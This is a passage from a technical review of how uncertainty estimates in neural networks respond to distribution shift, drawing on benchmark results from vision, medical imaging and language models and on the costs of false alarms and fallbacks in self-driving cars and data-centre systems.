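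This is saturation in Woods's sense. Remote assistance is economical because cars normally need help at different times. Suppose each of 800 cars asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. On average, about seven employees are busy. If a blackout makes every car ask once every five minutes, an average of 80 are busy. A context change affects many cars at once, so it increases demand when each request matters most. These rates are invented, and the real ones are not public. According to the county transport authority, SFCTA, Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars at a city hearing in March 2026.

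Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Other causes may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also disrupted mobile networks, which the cars would need to reach remote staff. A commentator for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Freeing them may require moving the cars in a certain order, which is difficult if remote staff deal with each one separately.

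Waymo can now mark a region as having a blackout, so cars there receive this context from outside and need to send fewer requests. It has also since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. Each car had detected that a particular light was out, but that was not enough to show that a third of the city had lost power. The alert combines requests from many cars to detect the larger change, much as a statistical test combines many weak signals from one camera.

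### When people are too slow

Many engineers would object that people cannot take over in time after a sudden change. At 72 km/h, a car travels 100 metres in the five seconds that someone might need to look up and understand the scene. A remote employee also has to wait for the request and the video to arrive. In Trapp's design, too, the system makes the emergency stop itself, and engineers get involved only afterwards.

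This argument is convincing about the first few seconds, and nothing in Woods's theory requires a person to grab the wheel. But stopping the car may not resolve the situation. In San Francisco, Waymo's cars behaved as cautious engineers had designed them to, and some blocked traffic as a result. Waiting at a junction for ten seconds is a sensible precaution, but a car that stays there for half an hour may keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. The automatic response has to come first, but how long it remains safe depends on how soon someone can resolve the situation.

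Waymo believes it can supply enough people for remote assistance. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, told the city's supervisors that the company analyses demand in detail and can increase the supply. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings of George Mason University says the outage highlights the need to regulate how robotaxi operators use remote help. SFMTA wants the state to require operators to have emergency plans that grow with fleet size and to rehearse them with the city's emergency services.

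Rehearsals would test whether the extra staff can arrive in time. An analysis of past demand may not show this for an event much larger than any so far. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and overload the mobile network at the same time. Marking the region as a blackout would then give the cars only part of the context, and they would probably need help with the rest.

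## Which kinds of change raise uncertainty in practice

Waymo can now tell its cars that a region has lost power, but only after somebody has noticed the outage. When no person, map or simple sensor reveals a change, the machine-learning component's uncertainty may be the only early signal. Whether it rises depends on the kind of change, the neural network and, to a surprising extent, the formula used to calculate uncertainty.

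### Two early tests

The best-known early test is *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), which compared methods such as the plain softmax, dropout and deep ensembles on images, newsgroup messages and records of clicks on online advertisements. They corrupted photographs with blur, noise and similar effects at five strengths. Stronger corruption lowered accuracy and worsened calibration for every method, though ensembles generally held up best. Temperature scaling, which rescales a network's logits so that its probabilities match its accuracy on normal data, worked well for small shifts but fell behind for large ones.

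A network's uncertainty can rise even when its confidence is poorly calibrated. Suppose fog lowers a network's accuracy from 95% to 60% and its average confidence from 96% to 80%. The network is now badly overconfident, because its confidence is 20 points higher than its accuracy, but a monitor could easily detect the 16-point drop in confidence. A manager therefore needs good calibration if it calculates a safe speed from the confidence, but can work with poorer calibration if it only has to detect a change.

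Fraunhofer IKS tested uncertainty methods for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection two years before it published Trapp's design. *Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2020) compared several methods on image classification, using metrics that reflect the needs of safety-critical systems. The methods detected some of the OOD inputs with a reasonable loss of overall accuracy, but Schwaiger and colleagues concluded that uncertainty methods alone were not sufficient for reliable OOD detection. Trapp's example of a component that detects "high uncertainty or an out-of-distribution problem" is compatible with this conclusion because it allows for a separate OOD detector.

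The 2020 test assumed that a network cannot be right about out-of-distribution data and should therefore always be uncertain about it. This is true of new classes, but a network may still correctly label a foggy street or a scan from a new machine, and high uncertainty would then be a false alarm. The result therefore doesn't establish what happens under other kinds of change.

### Corrupted images

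Ni, Houssineau and colleagues (2026), in *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning*, report a newer version of the corruption test. The networks learned the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and then received test images with 19 types of corruption at five strengths. DAPPr, the method that the paper introduces, trains a network to output an amount of evidence $\alpha_k$ for each of $K$ classes. With $\alpha_0$ as the total, the two kinds of uncertainty are

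$$\text{epistemic} = \frac{K}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \text{aleatoric} = 1 - \frac{\max_k \alpha_k}{\alpha_0}.$$

Epistemic uncertainty is high when there is little evidence for any class, and aleatoric uncertainty is high when the evidence doesn't favour one class. Aleatoric uncertainty, which is conceptually similar to 1 minus the maximum softmax probability (MSP), was used for corrupted images.

The score is the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of accepted images that are clean, and recall is the share of clean images accepted. A perfect detector scores 100, and guessing scores 50 if the test mixes equal numbers of clean and corrupted images.

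| Strength of corruption | Ordinary network, 1 − MSP | DAPPr |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 56.4 | 58.8 |
| 2 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| 3 | 65.9 | 69.8 |
| 4 | 69.9 | 74.3 |
| 5 (strongest) | 75.0 | 79.7 |

Detection depends far more on the strength of the corruption than on the method. DAPPr scores at most 4.7 points higher than the ordinary network, while both score about 20 points higher on the strongest corruption than on the mildest. The weak result for mild corruption may be harmless, because mild corruption probably causes few extra mistakes, but judging that would require the accuracy at each strength as well as the detection score. Pooling scores from many images would help detect mild corruption, since even the mildest leaves some trace in them.

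Real corruption can have the opposite effect. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) applied 24 detection methods to three medical tasks, each with its own network: classifying cells in tissue samples, recognising surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and distinguishing healthy brains from those with Alzheimer's disease on MRI scans. They then changed the images in natural ways, such as using a new scanner or showing a different part of the body.

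The table gives the AUROC for the MSP and two versions of the Mahalanobis distance. One version uses only the features just before the output, and the other combines distances from many layers.

| Task | Change | MSP | Distance, last features | Distance, many layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue | Different scanner | 0.534 | 0.586 | 0.992 |
| Tissue | Other tumour types, some from dogs | 0.559 | 0.632 | 0.918 |
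| Tissue | Cells from unrelated tests | 0.809 | 0.909 | 1.000 |
| Surgery | Smoke | 0.320 | 0.560 | 0.651 |
| Surgery | Other operations and instruments | 0.502 | 0.765 | 0.971 |
| Surgery | Bowel polyps, eye surgery | 0.325 | 0.515 | 0.985 |
| Brain | Different scanner or type of MRI scan | 0.370 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| Brain | Strokes, tumours, CT scans | 0.535 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| Brain | Hearts and abdomens | 0.785 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

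Smoke is the closest of these to fog on a road. The MSP scored 0.320 on it, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the network was usually more confident in smoke. Gutbrod and colleagues explain that moderate smoke often covers only parts of the image without instruments, which a network trained to recognise instruments probably ignores. This would explain a score near 0.5, but not one of 0.320. Surgeons produce the smoke when they coagulate tissue, so smoky images may show a different mix of instruments, perhaps ones that are easy for the network to recognise. The smoke may also have done little harm to accuracy, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

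An alarm that goes off only when uncertainty rises would miss this change however many images it pooled. A two-sided test, which reacts to a rise or a fall, would need about 25 independent images to detect a difference of this size 90% of the time, with 5% false alarms, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. An alarm that goes off only when uncertainty falls would miss other changes. The brain network was also more confident after a change of scanner or scan type, but it was less confident about images of hearts and abdomens.

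### New styles and new sites

Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested three object detectors trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The changed images came from COCO-O, which shows objects in bad weather and in paintings, handmade versions, cartoons, sketches and tattoos. They measured accuracy by mean average precision (mAP), which rewards a detector for finding objects, naming them correctly and placing boxes accurately around them. The table gives the change in mAP and in entropy relative to normal photographs, with Monte Carlo dropout as the method:

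| Images | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Entropy | YOLOv8x: mAP | Entropy | RT-DETRx: mAP | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | −38% | +38% | −17% | +9% | −12% | +1% |
| Paintings | −45% | +62% | −23% | +12% | −8% | +7% |
| Handmade objects | −62% | +89% | −48% | +11% | −37% | +22% |
| Cartoons | −67% | +73% | −58% | +13% | −50% | +17% |
| Sketches | −78% | +65% | −60% | +12% | −55% | +12% |
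| Tattoos | −76% | +97% | −69% | +22% | −69% | +33% |

Entropy rose in every case, as Trapp expected, but the size of the rise didn't closely match the loss of accuracy. RT-DETRx lost more accuracy in bad weather than on paintings, yet its entropy hardly rose. Faster R-CNN did worse on sketches than on handmade objects but was less uncertain about the sketches. Bad weather, the change that matters most for driving, produced the smallest rise for all three detectors. Whether a monitor could use a rise of 1% or 9% depends on how much entropy varies between normal images, which averages don't show.

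New sites give mixed results too. On tissue images from a different scanner, the MSP detected the change little better than chance, as did the ensemble's entropy on small batches in D3M's lymph-node test. On brain scans, distance measures detected the new scanner and scan type almost perfectly, while the MSP tended to indicate less uncertainty on the changed scans than on familiar ones.

The many-layer distance did best almost everywhere, but its figures probably overstate how well it would work in practice. It weights the layers using labelled examples that include changed images, which an engineer won't have for an unforeseen change. It also seems to detect a change of scanner more than a change of disease. It separated tissue almost perfectly when the species, scanner and laboratory had all changed along with the tumour type, but did much worse when only the tumour type had changed.

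Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested whether uncertainty still marks a network's errors at a new site. The network decides whether each pixel in a photograph of the retina shows a blood vessel. Maganti trained it on DRIVE, a set of 40 photographs with half reserved for testing, and then tested it on two other sets with different cameras and patients. The patients in one of these sets were children. The Dice score, which measures the overlap between predicted and true vessels, fell by 6.5 points, but the AUROC for identifying wrong pixels by their uncertainty stayed above 0.83.

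This is encouraging for a doctor who wants to know which pixels to check. It is weaker evidence for an alarm about the context, because such an alarm needs the overall level of uncertainty to rise, and this AUROC depends only on how the pixels rank. If a new camera doubled or halved the uncertainty of every pixel, the ranking would be the same.

One of Maganti's rules refers the most uncertain 25% of pixels in each image to a person, which cut the error rate among the remaining pixels by 79.5% on the original data. Because the rule refers the same share of every image, easy or hard, the amount referred can't indicate a change of site. With a fixed uncertainty threshold, the amount could rise and serve as an alarm. On the original data, images with higher average uncertainty tended to have lower Dice scores, so the average may contain some of the information that an alarm needs.

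### New classes

A classifier will always mislabel an input from a class it wasn't trained on, so new classes are the clearest case in which uncertainty should rise. In ordinary photographs, uncertainty can detect new classes well. Ni and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-100, which contains images of other classes in the same style. If the test mixes the two datasets in equal numbers, random guessing has an AUPR of 50.

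| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUPR for new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 82.8% | 45.6 |
| Evidential deep learning | 83.6% | 84.2 |
| DAPPr | 92.0% | 89.4 |
| Ensemble | 93.8% | 89.9 |

Evidential deep learning is an older method that, like DAPPr, outputs amounts of evidence. It was about as accurate as dropout, but one of the two methods detected most new classes while the other did no better than chance. A network's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its uncertainty will reveal new classes.

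Unbalanced training data also makes new classes harder to detect. When the rarest class had a tenth as many training images as the most common, DAPPr's AUPR fell from 89.4 to 84.3, and with a hundredth as many it fell to 71.8. A network's uncertainty is presumably also high for familiar classes with few training examples, so a new class stands out less. Carmakers have many pictures of cars and few of overturned lorries, so the results for unbalanced data are more realistic.

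In the medical tests, the MSP hardly reacted to new classes that resembled the old ones, with scores between 0.50 and 0.56. When the surgical network identified an instrument as a "grasper" in normal images, its average confidence was 79%. It gave the same label to many robotic instruments from operations on pigs, with a higher average confidence of 94%. The features of these instruments lay close to those of graspers, just as dogs' features overlapped with cats' in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

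Obviously unrelated images raised uncertainty in the tissue and brain networks, but the surgical network was more confident on images of bowel polyps and eye surgery than on its own kind of image. For polyps, it gave its "no instrument" class higher scores than it did on normal images. That may be the right answer, since "no instrument" can apply to an image of nearly anything. If so, a benchmark that counts every such image as a missed change is too strict, although a surgeon would presumably still want to know that the camera is pointed at the wrong organ.

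The ranking of the methods also depends on the kind of image. Methods that use probabilities or logits did better than those that use features alone on ImageNet photographs, but worse on medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images vary less and fall into fewer classes, which may keep the features of each class closer together. They have not tested this explanation. A carmaker or hospital that selects a detector using a benchmark of everyday photographs could easily choose the wrong one.

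### Gradual drift

Few tests introduce a change gradually and track the uncertainty as it develops. The five corruption strengths are separate tests, and they don't show what happens when a few changed images appear among thousands of normal ones.

A simple calculation gives an idea. If a share $w$ of inputs comes from the changed context, the average uncertainty is

$$\bar u = (1-w)\,u_{\text{normal}} + w\,u_{\text{changed}}.$$

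If a tenth of the objects that the detectors find suddenly looked like tattoos, Faster R-CNN's average entropy would rise by about 10%, RT-DETRx's by 3% and YOLOv8x's by 2%. Detecting a gap in average entropy that is a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many images, so a monitor that needs 149 independent images to detect a complete change would need almost 15,000 when the change affects one image in ten.

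This calculation covers the easy case, in which the new inputs raise uncertainty. If a car drives more at night and its network was trained well on night scenes, average uncertainty moves towards its usual level for those scenes, which may be higher or lower than before. The best evidence on slow drift in real data is still D3M's test on hospital records, which covered a single task.

### Language models

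A language model meets a new context when its users start to ask about something else. Ni and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about elementary science. They then tried to detect, from the model's uncertainty, questions from three other sets. The AUROC, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was:

| Method | Science, hard | Science, easy | Common sense |
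|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.604 | 0.533 | 0.637 |
| Ensemble | 0.607 | 0.541 | 0.638 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.773 | 0.742 | 0.783 |
| DAPPr | 0.904 | 0.951 | 0.902 |

With ordinary training, the new questions barely raised uncertainty. An ensemble hardly helped, perhaps because all its members came from the same pretrained model and so made similar predictions. Changing the training objective made uncertainty rise much more on the new questions, without reducing accuracy on the original ones (89.5% for DAPPr, 88.1% for ordinary training).

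The comparison doesn't include accuracy on the new questions, so it doesn't show that DAPPr solves the problem. The easy science questions cover much the same school material as OpenBookQA, and a model that can answer one set can probably answer much of the other. If so, the model that scored 0.533 was confident because it was right, and DAPPr, which scored 0.951, is good at detecting unfamiliar question sets but would raise a lot of false alarms. The same doubt applied to BART's confident answers on SNLI.

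These figures come from the model's numerical outputs. A chatbot can also write that it is 90% sure, but training can influence that text separately from the probabilities behind it. Evidence about one kind of uncertainty therefore doesn't necessarily apply to the other.

### How much is due to the architecture?

The object detectors seem to offer the clearest evidence that architecture matters, since Faster R-CNN's entropy nearly doubled on tattoos while the entropy of the other two rose by 22% and 33%. Müller and colleagues see the smaller increases as a sign of overconfidence in YOLOv8x and RT-DETRx, though part of the difference comes from the formula used to calculate entropy.

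Faster R-CNN uses softmax, so its entropy covers one probability distribution over all the classes. The other two detectors answer a separate yes-or-no question for each class, and their uncertainty is the average entropy of those answers,

$$H = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\Big[-p_c\log_2 p_c - (1-p_c)\log_2(1-p_c)\Big].$$

COCO has $C = 80$ classes, and a single yes-or-no answer has an entropy of at most 1 bit, so $H$ cannot exceed $1/80 = 0.0125$ when a detector is in doubt about only one class. YOLOv8x already averaged 0.0092 on normal photographs. Doubt about one class could therefore raise $H$ by at most 36%, and $H$ could double only if other classes became plausible too. If only one class matters, the rise to 0.0112 on tattoos corresponds to a fall in confidence from about 79% to 69%. That is a larger reaction than the 22% rise in $H$ suggests, but it is still far too small for a detector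 that has lost more than two thirds of its accuracy.

RT-DETRx has the opposite problem. Its average uncertainty score on normal photographs was 0.0936, of which the class it reports can contribute at most 0.0125, or 13%. The rest must come from small probabilities for dozens of other classes. The score would therefore hardly change if the detector went from certain to completely undecided about whether a shape is a dog.

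The detectors also discard boxes below a confidence threshold, so the average entropy covers only the boxes that remain. With a threshold of 0.5, a pedestrian's box whose score drops from 0.6 to 0.3 in fog disappears from the average instead of raising it. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to this threshold.

YOLOv8x, a convolutional network, and RT-DETRx, a transformer, can be compared more fairly because they use the same formula. RT-DETRx reacted more strongly to tattoos but much less to bad weather, so neither design is better in every case. Li and colleagues had found clearer differences among classifiers. The MSP missed far fewer changed images in a very large network than in a small one, but the networks also differed in their training data, so size and design may not fully explain the differences.

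Changing the uncertainty measure can make just as much difference, even with the same network. In Maganti's retinal test, dropout had an AUROC of 0.722 for finding wrong pixels. Comparing the network's predictions for flipped and rotated copies of the same image raised this to 0.881 and took a third of the time. Errors in that test occur mostly at the edges of vessels and at thin tips, where a small disturbance of the image can change the prediction.

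| Kind of change | Typical response of uncertainty | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption | Rises with the strength of the corruption, hard to detect when mild | Networks trained to ignore that corruption |
| Natural loss of visibility | Small to moderate rise in bad weather | Confidence *increased* in surgical smoke |
| New style, such as sketches | Rises, but not in proportion to the damage | Strong rise in Faster R-CNN, partly due to the formula |
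| New scanner or hospital | Little change, or a fall | Uncertainty still located errors in retinal images |
| New classes, ordinary photographs | Clear rise with ensembles and evidence-based training | Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR, classes whose features overlap with old ones |
| New classes, medical images | Close to no change when they resemble old ones | Clear rise for unrelated tissue and body parts, but not in surgery |
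| Gradual drift | Grows with the share of changed inputs, so detection is slow | May fall if the new mix is easier |
| New questions for a language model | Little change after ordinary fine-tuning | Strong rise with DAPPr, possibly on questions the model can answer |
| Only the right answer changes | None | None, unless the inputs change as well |

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

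Most of these tests give uncertainty measures an advantage they would not have in service, or judge them by a standard that doesn't matter there. Gutbrod and colleagues used natural changes but tuned the detectors on examples from the same collections that supplied part of the test. Müller and colleagues reported accuracy alongside entropy but set no alarm threshold. Lee and Har set their robot's threshold from normal attempts, as a real system would have to, but did so mostly in simulation.

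A better experiment would test networks already in use in cars or hospitals. The researchers would choose each detector, its settings and its threshold in advance, using only normal data, and publish those choices. Then they would wait for natural changes, such as the first fog of autumn, a replaced scanner or a fleet's move to another city. They would also have to include harmless changes, such as green cars becoming popular. After each change, people would label a random sample of images to check whether the network still performed as well as its contract guarantees. The researchers would report how many harmful changes triggered an alarm, how soon it came, and how many harmless changes triggered one.

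Each change would count as one observation, no matter how many images it produced. A thousand frames from one foggy morning would count once, even if the AUROC calculated from them were high. If a detector caught all of 29 independent harmful changes, a true miss rate of 10% or more would be unlikely, because a detector with that miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all ($0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$). Each kind of change would need its own set of 29 examples, which would be expensive but feasible for a large fleet or a network of hospitals.

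The same recordings could go through a batch test, a novelty detector and a plain weather sensor, to compare all three with the uncertainty estimates on the same changes. Running each uncertainty formula on several architectures would also separate the effect of the formula from that of the architecture, which the detector comparison mixes up.

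## How reliable the signal must be for the system to benefit

Even a detector that did well in such an experiment could make a car worse, because the car would also react to needless alarms. A mediocre detector may still be useful if reacting has almost no downside. Whether a detector helps depends on how often the context changes, how much harm a timely reaction prevents and how much harm a needless one does.

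### Forty true alarms and 50,000 false ones

Suppose a car's network processes a million inputs, and 100 of them come from a changed context. A detector flags 40% of the changed inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the normal ones, so it raises 40 true alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a thousand is true, even though the detector is eight times as likely to flag a changed input as a normal one. At ten inputs a second, the car would get a false alarm every two seconds on average.

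Let $H$ be the average harm that a fallback avoids when the alarm is true, and $C$ the cost of a needless fallback, in the same unit. Acting on the alarms pays if

$$40\,H > 49{,}995\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{C} > 1{,}250 \text{ (approximately)}.$$

If accidents are the only harm considered, a true alarm must be 1,250 times as likely to prevent a crash as a needless fallback is to cause an equally bad one. If a needless fallback only loses ten seconds, a true alarm must be worth about three and a half hours. Saving a life is worth far more than that, but $H$ is an average over all true alarms, and most changed inputs would not have led to a crash.

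For the general rule, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that come from a changed context, $\beta$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $\alpha$ the share of normal inputs that it flags. Then acting pays if

$$\frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

Engineers can improve only the second factor, which is 0.05/0.40, or 0.125, in the example. The first depends on where and when the car drives, and it matters much more here:

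| Share of changed inputs | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,250 |
| 1 in 100 | 12 |
| 1 in 10 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.125 |

The same alarm is therefore much more trustworthy on a morning when fog is forecast. A system that receives the forecast could lower its threshold for that morning and raise it again afterwards.

Raising the threshold makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but it can reduce the net gain. Suppose the scores of normal and changed inputs follow bell curves of equal width. If the threshold is raised until the detector flags only one normal input in 10,000, it raises about 100 false alarms and catches one of the 100 changed inputs. If $H$ is 1,000 times $C$, this higher threshold gives a small net gain, while the original gives a loss. If $H$ is 10,000 times $C$, both give a net gain, but the original's is about 35 times as large because it catches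 more changes.

These calculations treat each input separately. Changes usually last, so averaging over inputs can remove many false alarms at the price of a delay.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted false alarms per minute of driving instead of per input. Their monitor is a small network that uses a driving planner's internal signals to predict whether the planned path will come within a metre of another road user. They tested it with four planners on recorded city driving. The better version of the monitor detected 34% to 54% of the dangerous episodes with one false alarm every two minutes, and 71% to 84% with one every 30 seconds.

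The planners produced a new dangerous plan every 26 to 45 seconds, so false alarms were roughly as common as true ones. If dangerous plans were a thousand times rarer, the same false-alarm rate would give about a thousand false alarms for each true one. The test recordings total only 50 minutes, which is too short to establish a rate as low as one false alarm an hour, the example Xiong and colleagues give of what a real car would need.

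### Computer systems that drop uncertain predictions

Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues (2026) tested a simple scheme in three computer systems in *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure*: if a model's uncertainty exceeds a threshold, the system ignores the prediction and uses a safer method. In a data centre, falling back needlessly may waste only a little computing time.

The first system helps Google's engineers design servers by predicting how much memory bandwidth a workload will use. Six ordinary models trained on measurements from four types of server had average errors of 7% to 9% on those types but 56% to 94% on a new type called Amber. A Bayesian neural network, which produces a range of predictions, still had an average error of 48% on Amber, but its uncertainty rose from 1.2 to 15.6 gigabytes a second. An engineer who gets this warning can discard the design or run a detailed simulation,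 which takes hours.

The Bayesian network, when trained on only two server types, had an uncertainty of 15.0 on Amber but 1.9 and 3.4 on the other two new types. Its error on those two was only 12% to 13%, so its uncertainty distinguished harmful from harmless novelty. But three new server types are a small sample, and the experiment did not test whether engineers designed better servers. On familiar servers, the Bayesian network was slightly less accurate than the best ordinary model, with an error of 8.7% compared with 6.6%.

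The second system, Sinan, allocates processors to the parts of a web application. Its training data included no loads above 150 simulated users. Failures to meet the response-time target rose from 5% at 200 users to over 22% at 450. The fallback was a standard rule that adds processors when the existing ones are busy. It ran alongside the model, so switching to it took no extra time. A more cautious rule produced the fewest failures when used alone, but it allocated up to three times as much processor capacity.

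In the third system, a network called Heimdall predicts whether a solid-state disk will respond slowly to a request, and redirects the request if so. When a request looked unfamiliar, the researchers sent it to two disks at once and cancelled the slower copy. They judged unfamiliarity by the request's distance from the centre of the training data, which they measured in two ways. With the simpler measure, 5.22% of requests were flagged, the average delay fell by 12%, and the delay that only one request in a thousand exceeds fell by 56%. With the other, 17.25% were flagged, and the same two delays fell by 18% and 57%.

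No method of estimating uncertainty was best in all three systems. *Conformal prediction*, one of the methods in the table, uses past errors on similar inputs to calculate a range that should contain the right answer. A wide range means high uncertainty.

| Method | Server design | Processor allocation | Disk requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Takes under a minute, which is fast enough | 4–16% fewer failures, but replaces the existing model | Takes 238 microseconds, too slow |
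| Conformal prediction | No result | 2–11% fewer failures, keeps the existing model | Takes about 500 microseconds, or flags 99.84% of requests |
| Distance from training data | No result | Fewer failures than Sinan alone | Takes 7 microseconds, works well |

The disk result supports novelty detection more than predictive uncertainty, because the distance depends only on the request, not on Heimdall's prediction. In the two running systems, part of the gain may come from the quality of the fallback. Comparing them with a system that dropped the same share of predictions at random would show how much the signal contributed.

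### Why a car in traffic is different

Under the decision rule, these systems could benefit from imperfect signals. Suppose a needless copy of a request occupies a disk for 0.1 milliseconds, while a useful one avoids a delay of 4 milliseconds. Duplicating requests then saves more time than it wastes if more than one alarm in 41 is true. Changed inputs were also common in the Sinan test, where the load was unfamiliar for ten of the sixteen minutes. With unfamiliar load that common, the detector from the first example would raise about 13 true alarms for each false one.

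These fallbacks also work independently of the model that failed. The second disk responds at its usual speed whether or not Heimdall's prediction is accurate, and a rule based on processor use doesn't need Sinan. A car, by contrast, can't try two roads at once or undo hard braking that turns out to be unnecessary. Slowing down on a motorway forces the cars behind to react, and stopping can block an ambulance.

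Two simulated driving tests measured what happens when a car acts on its alarms. In one, Xiong and colleagues connected their monitor to a planner called UniAD and made the car brake to a standstill at the first alarm. They ran each of 20 dangerous scenes 50 times. The collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, even though the monitor is far from perfect.

Every scene in that test was dangerous, so braking was nearly always a sensible choice, and a car that stopped too early lost nothing. The result shows how much harm a true alarm can prevent, but not the drawbacks of needless braking in ordinary traffic. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this limit and don't claim that the system is ready for real roads.

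The other test accounts for the car getting stuck. *AutoAgent0* (2026) compares several monitors on 160 simulated routes, half ordinary and half altered to include unusual situations. The driving model chooses between candidate paths by scoring them. An uncertainty monitor signalled the car to slow down when no path scored clearly best. Without the monitor, the car succeeded on 60 of the 80 ordinary routes and 42 of the 80 altered ones. With it, the car succeeded on 48 ordinary routes and 26 altered ones.

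The average driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other infractions, rose slightly from 66.7 to 67.6. This would fit a car that avoids some accidents but gets stuck more often, although the score cannot separate the two effects. Each route was run only once, and the researchers who built this monitor were promoting a rival method.

Their own method checks each planned path against fixed rules, for example whether it would hit a detected object. They added its parts one at a time, with braking as the fallback until the last step:

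| System | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving model alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With rule-based checks | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With better detection of the surroundings as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With manoeuvres such as reversing or driving around an obstacle as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The rule-based checks prevented most collisions but made the car slightly less likely to succeed. Better detection improved both results, because the car missed fewer road users and braked for fewer things that weren't there. The extra manoeuvres then helped the car finish more routes but nearly tripled the collisions. Whether adding them makes the system better depends on how much a collision matters compared with a car that gets stuck.

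Ordinary uncertainty scores would have been a poor trigger in the test by Xiong and colleagues. They used Monte Carlo dropout and scored uncertainty by how much the planned path varied. The score's AUROC for predicting dangerous plans was 0.64 on recorded driving and 0.50 in the simulator, where it was no better than guessing. The score can be high when the planner varies between two safe paths, and low when it consistently plans a path that leads to a crash.

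### When the alarm comes late

An alarm can be correct and still come too late. The uncertainty monitor in *AutoAgent0* acted only after three consecutive warnings, a common way to filter out brief disturbances. In one run, a warning appeared but did not persist, and the car hit a pedestrian.

This kind of filter reduces false alarms but delays detection. Suppose the detector from the first example receives ten inputs a second, each independent of the last. If a single warning is enough to trigger an alarm, the detector raises a false alarm every two seconds on average and takes a quarter of a second to detect a change. If it needs three warnings in a row, it raises a false alarm only every 14 minutes but takes 2.4 seconds to detect a change, in which time a car at 72 km/h travels 49 metres. In real video, false warnings tend to come in runs, so the filter removes fewer of them than this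 calculation suggests.

The acceptable delay depends on the danger. In the braking test, collisions with stationary objects fell from 36.6% to 0.6%, but head-on collisions fell only from 85.2% to 55.6%. An oncoming car leaves less time to brake, and it can still hit a car that has stopped.

Even a timely alarm may have no effect if another part of the system overrides it. The monitors that *AutoAgent0* tested could replace the planned path only with one that scored higher. When animals crossed the road in one run, a monitor based on safe distances signaled the car to brake, but the original plan scored higher, so the car kept going.

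### Switching back and forth

If uncertainty fluctuates around the threshold, the manager may switch to the fallback, return to normal and switch again within seconds. Such switching is uncomfortable and can be dangerous even if each mode is safe by itself. *SoK* (Bulusu, 2025), a review of research on systems that link software to physical processes, warns that a change of mode can push such a system from a safe region into an unstable one.

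In an invented example, a controller tracks the errors in a car's sideways position $p$ and heading $h$. In one mode, each step sets $p$ to $2h$ and $h$ to 0. In the other, each step sets $h$ to $2p$ and $p$ to 0. Either mode alone removes both errors within two steps. But if the system switches modes at every step, the error can double each time, so a heading error of 1 becomes a position error of 2, then a heading error of 4, then a position error of 8. Testing each mode separately would not reveal this problem.

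Repeated interventions occur in driving tests. The system in *AutoAgent0* triggered its fallback 54.2 times per kilometre when braking was the only option. The rate fell to 20.3 when it could also drive around obstacles, probably because the car no longer kept stopping in front of the same obstacle.

Engineers can reduce switching by using two thresholds, a high one to enter the fallback and a lower one to leave it, or by requiring the system to stay in each mode for a minimum time. Both remedies keep the car in the fallback longer than necessary after a false alarm, which raises $C$. A minimum time in normal mode also delays the response to a new danger.

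### When the fallback or the monitor shares the fault

A car that pulls over because its camera is unreliable still has to find the hard shoulder. If it uses the same camera to do so, the fault that triggered the fallback can also make the fallback fail. Simple braking needs less information about the surroundings, which is one reason it's a popular fallback.

The more ambitious manoeuvres in *AutoAgent0* depend on accurate perception of the scene. Replacing the detected surroundings with the simulator's exact data raised successful routes from 83.4% to 90.3% and reduced collisions from 0.145 to 0.110 per route. In one failed run, the language model that selected the manoeuvres misjudged how a blocking vehicle was moving and which way to go around it. It switched from creeping forward to swerving left and back again, but the car still collided and ran out of time.

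Some theoretical guarantees assume that a usable fallback exists. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this assumption among the limitations of its method for simulated driving.

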